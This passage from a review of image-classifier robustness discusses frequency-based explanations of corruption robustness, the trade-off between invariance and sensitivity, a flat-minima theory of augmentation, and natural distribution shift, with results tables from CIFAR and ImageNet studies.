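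Kamath and colleagues recovered part of the loss by training in three stages, raising the rotation range from 120 to 180 degrees and the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 8/255. The trade-off therefore depends partly on the training method. Larger networks and more images might reduce it further, as they did for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

### Low and high frequencies

An image can be broken down into waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and form broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form edges and fine texture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this distinction to explain why training on noise helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. Random noise has far more high-frequency content than natural images do, whereas fog and reduced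 contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

In one study, researchers added single wave patterns of a fixed strength to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples were much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. With noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

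The results on common corruptions mostly fit. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
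| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

The large losses on fog and contrast don't show up in an average over all corruptions. AutoAugment, which uses varied operations, avoided these losses even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes. It did worse than ordinary training only on pixelation.

Filtering the input gave more direct evidence. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on foggy images and from 44.5% to 49.1% on low-contrast images, while removing high frequencies lowered both accuracies by about ten points or more.

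But training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't guarantee robustness to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the content of natural images. The frequency account is therefore more reliable for high-frequency corruptions.

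Removing high frequencies from an image, for example with JPEG compression, doesn't stop attackers, because they can still use lower ones. After adversarial training, the perturbations that still fooled the network were mostly low-frequency.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) used a training penalty to control more directly which frequencies a network responds to. A bias towards low frequencies worked best on blurred ImageNet-C images, but robustness to weather and digital corruptions required sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies.

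### When the answer should change

A network can be wrong to keep its answer when an input changes, although robustness research usually treats a changed answer as the mistake. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's internal activations.

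*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an MNIST example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. A network that is robust to any change of 20 pixels still classifies the changed image as a 3, which is wrong. In general, if the smallest change that alters an image's true class has size $\varepsilon^*$, a network that gives the same answer for every change up to some $\varepsilon>\varepsilon^*$ must misclassify the original image, the changed one, or both.

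To make such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, looked for the most similar digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it, within the limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

One network had a certificate that 87% of its answers on MNIST test images were correct and would stay the same under any $L_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On hand-altered images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it assumed that no change within the limit could alter the true class.

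Adversarial training made networks agree with people less often on images whose class had changed. At a perturbation limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these images, and an adversarially trained network agreed on none. Only about a fifth of the automatically altered images changed class at this limit, so the percentages are rough. Adding rotations and shifts to adversarial training increased agreement, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than ordinary ones.

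A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual limit for photographs, which is 8/255, or about 0.03. The problem may still begin at 8/255, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also misclassify about 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at that limit.

### The flat-minima account

Varied augmentation seems to help with many kinds of change, and *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers a general explanation. A trained network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise its loss. Changing the input can have the same effect as changing the weights. For example, if a model multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, raising the input to 3.3 gives 6.6, and so does raising the weight to 2.2. Training that keeps the loss low on slightly altered images should therefore also keep it low for slightly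 altered weights.

Their theory bounds the error on a new distribution by the sum of three terms: the loss on the augmented training images, half the distance between the old and new distributions, and a term that shrinks as the minimum gets flatter. Augmentation can't reduce the distance term, so the bound is of little use for a very different domain.

The theory's main condition is that the augmentation must be able to produce every image within some distance of the original. This is very demanding. Rotating an image by different angles, for example, produces only a curve through the space of possible images and doesn't fill the region around the original. The theory also assumes that the network fits the augmented images perfectly, and it excludes methods that change labels, such as mixup.

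Yoo and Yoon tested a looser version by measuring how many augmented images lie close to the original. The table's second column gives the percentage of augmented CIFAR-100 images within an $L_2$ distance of 0.5 of the original. The next three give error rates, and the last two give accuracy on unfamiliar domains, all in per cent. PixMix blends other pictures into the image. Office-Home, like PACS, contains pictures in several styles.

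| Training | Nearby images | CIFAR-100-C error | $L_2$ attack error | $L_\infty$ attack error | PACS accuracy | Office-Home accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 59.1 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 79.8 | 68.2 |
| AugMix | 9.9 | 42.6 | 92.8 | 99.7 | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 46.6 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 35.1 | 90.1 | 99.6 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DeepAugment | 0.0 | 62.3 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 64.4 | 44.7 |
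| StyleAug | 0.0 | 70.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 64.5 |

On CIFAR-100-C, the three methods that produce nearby images improved robustness, while the other two reduced it. The same three gave flatter minima on all three of the paper's measures. Yoo and Yoon's figures don't support their conclusion that more nearby images bring more robustness. PixMix produces far fewer nearby images than AugMix but did better on corruptions. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produce similar numbers of nearby images, yet DeepAugment improved the ImageNet-C score by 12.7 points, while AugMix barely improved it.

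The account fits the other test results even less well. StyleAug had the best result on PACS even though it produces no nearby images. Under $L_\infty$ attack, the error stayed above 98% for every method on every dataset, so none gave useful protection.

### Natural distribution shift

Corruptions, attacks and repainted images are all synthetic changes, made by altering existing pictures. A network in use also receives new photographs that differ from its training images in ways nobody designed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic changes helps with such photographs.

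More accurate networks usually do better on any test set, so they measured how far each network exceeded expectations. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy on the standard one. A network's effective robustness is

$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}).$$

If ordinary networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 64% on a new test set, a network that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on the new set has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

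Models' accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce that test set. Newer architectures did better on ImageNetV2 only by as much as their higher standard accuracy predicted. Robustness to synthetic changes at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts, and most methods designed to improve robustness gave no benefit on natural shifts.

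Adversarial training was a partial exception. Taori and colleagues tested networks on the worst of several neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to a human viewer. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But they were less accurate to begin with, and on the worst frames the adversarially trained ResNet-50s still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below ordinary ones.

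Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Among the more accurate models, effective robustness on new datasets was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Size alone wasn't enough, since of two networks trained with the same collection of 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

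Recent results also suggest that large, varied training sets help more than augmentation, but they don't isolate the effect of the data. DINOv3's lead on ImageNet-C may come partly from the model's size, and ImageNet-C is a synthetic test. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, the best of five augmentations gained only 0.3 points on Office-Home. Wang, Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of variety by adding images without lengthening adversarial training. The added images raised clean and robust accuracy only slightly.

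For small shifts, architecture can matter more than training data. The alias-free convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet, was more stable under one-pixel shifts than OpenCLIP, which was trained on far more images. Increasing model size doesn't necessarily help either, since the larger versions of Qwen3-VL were no more stable than the smallest.
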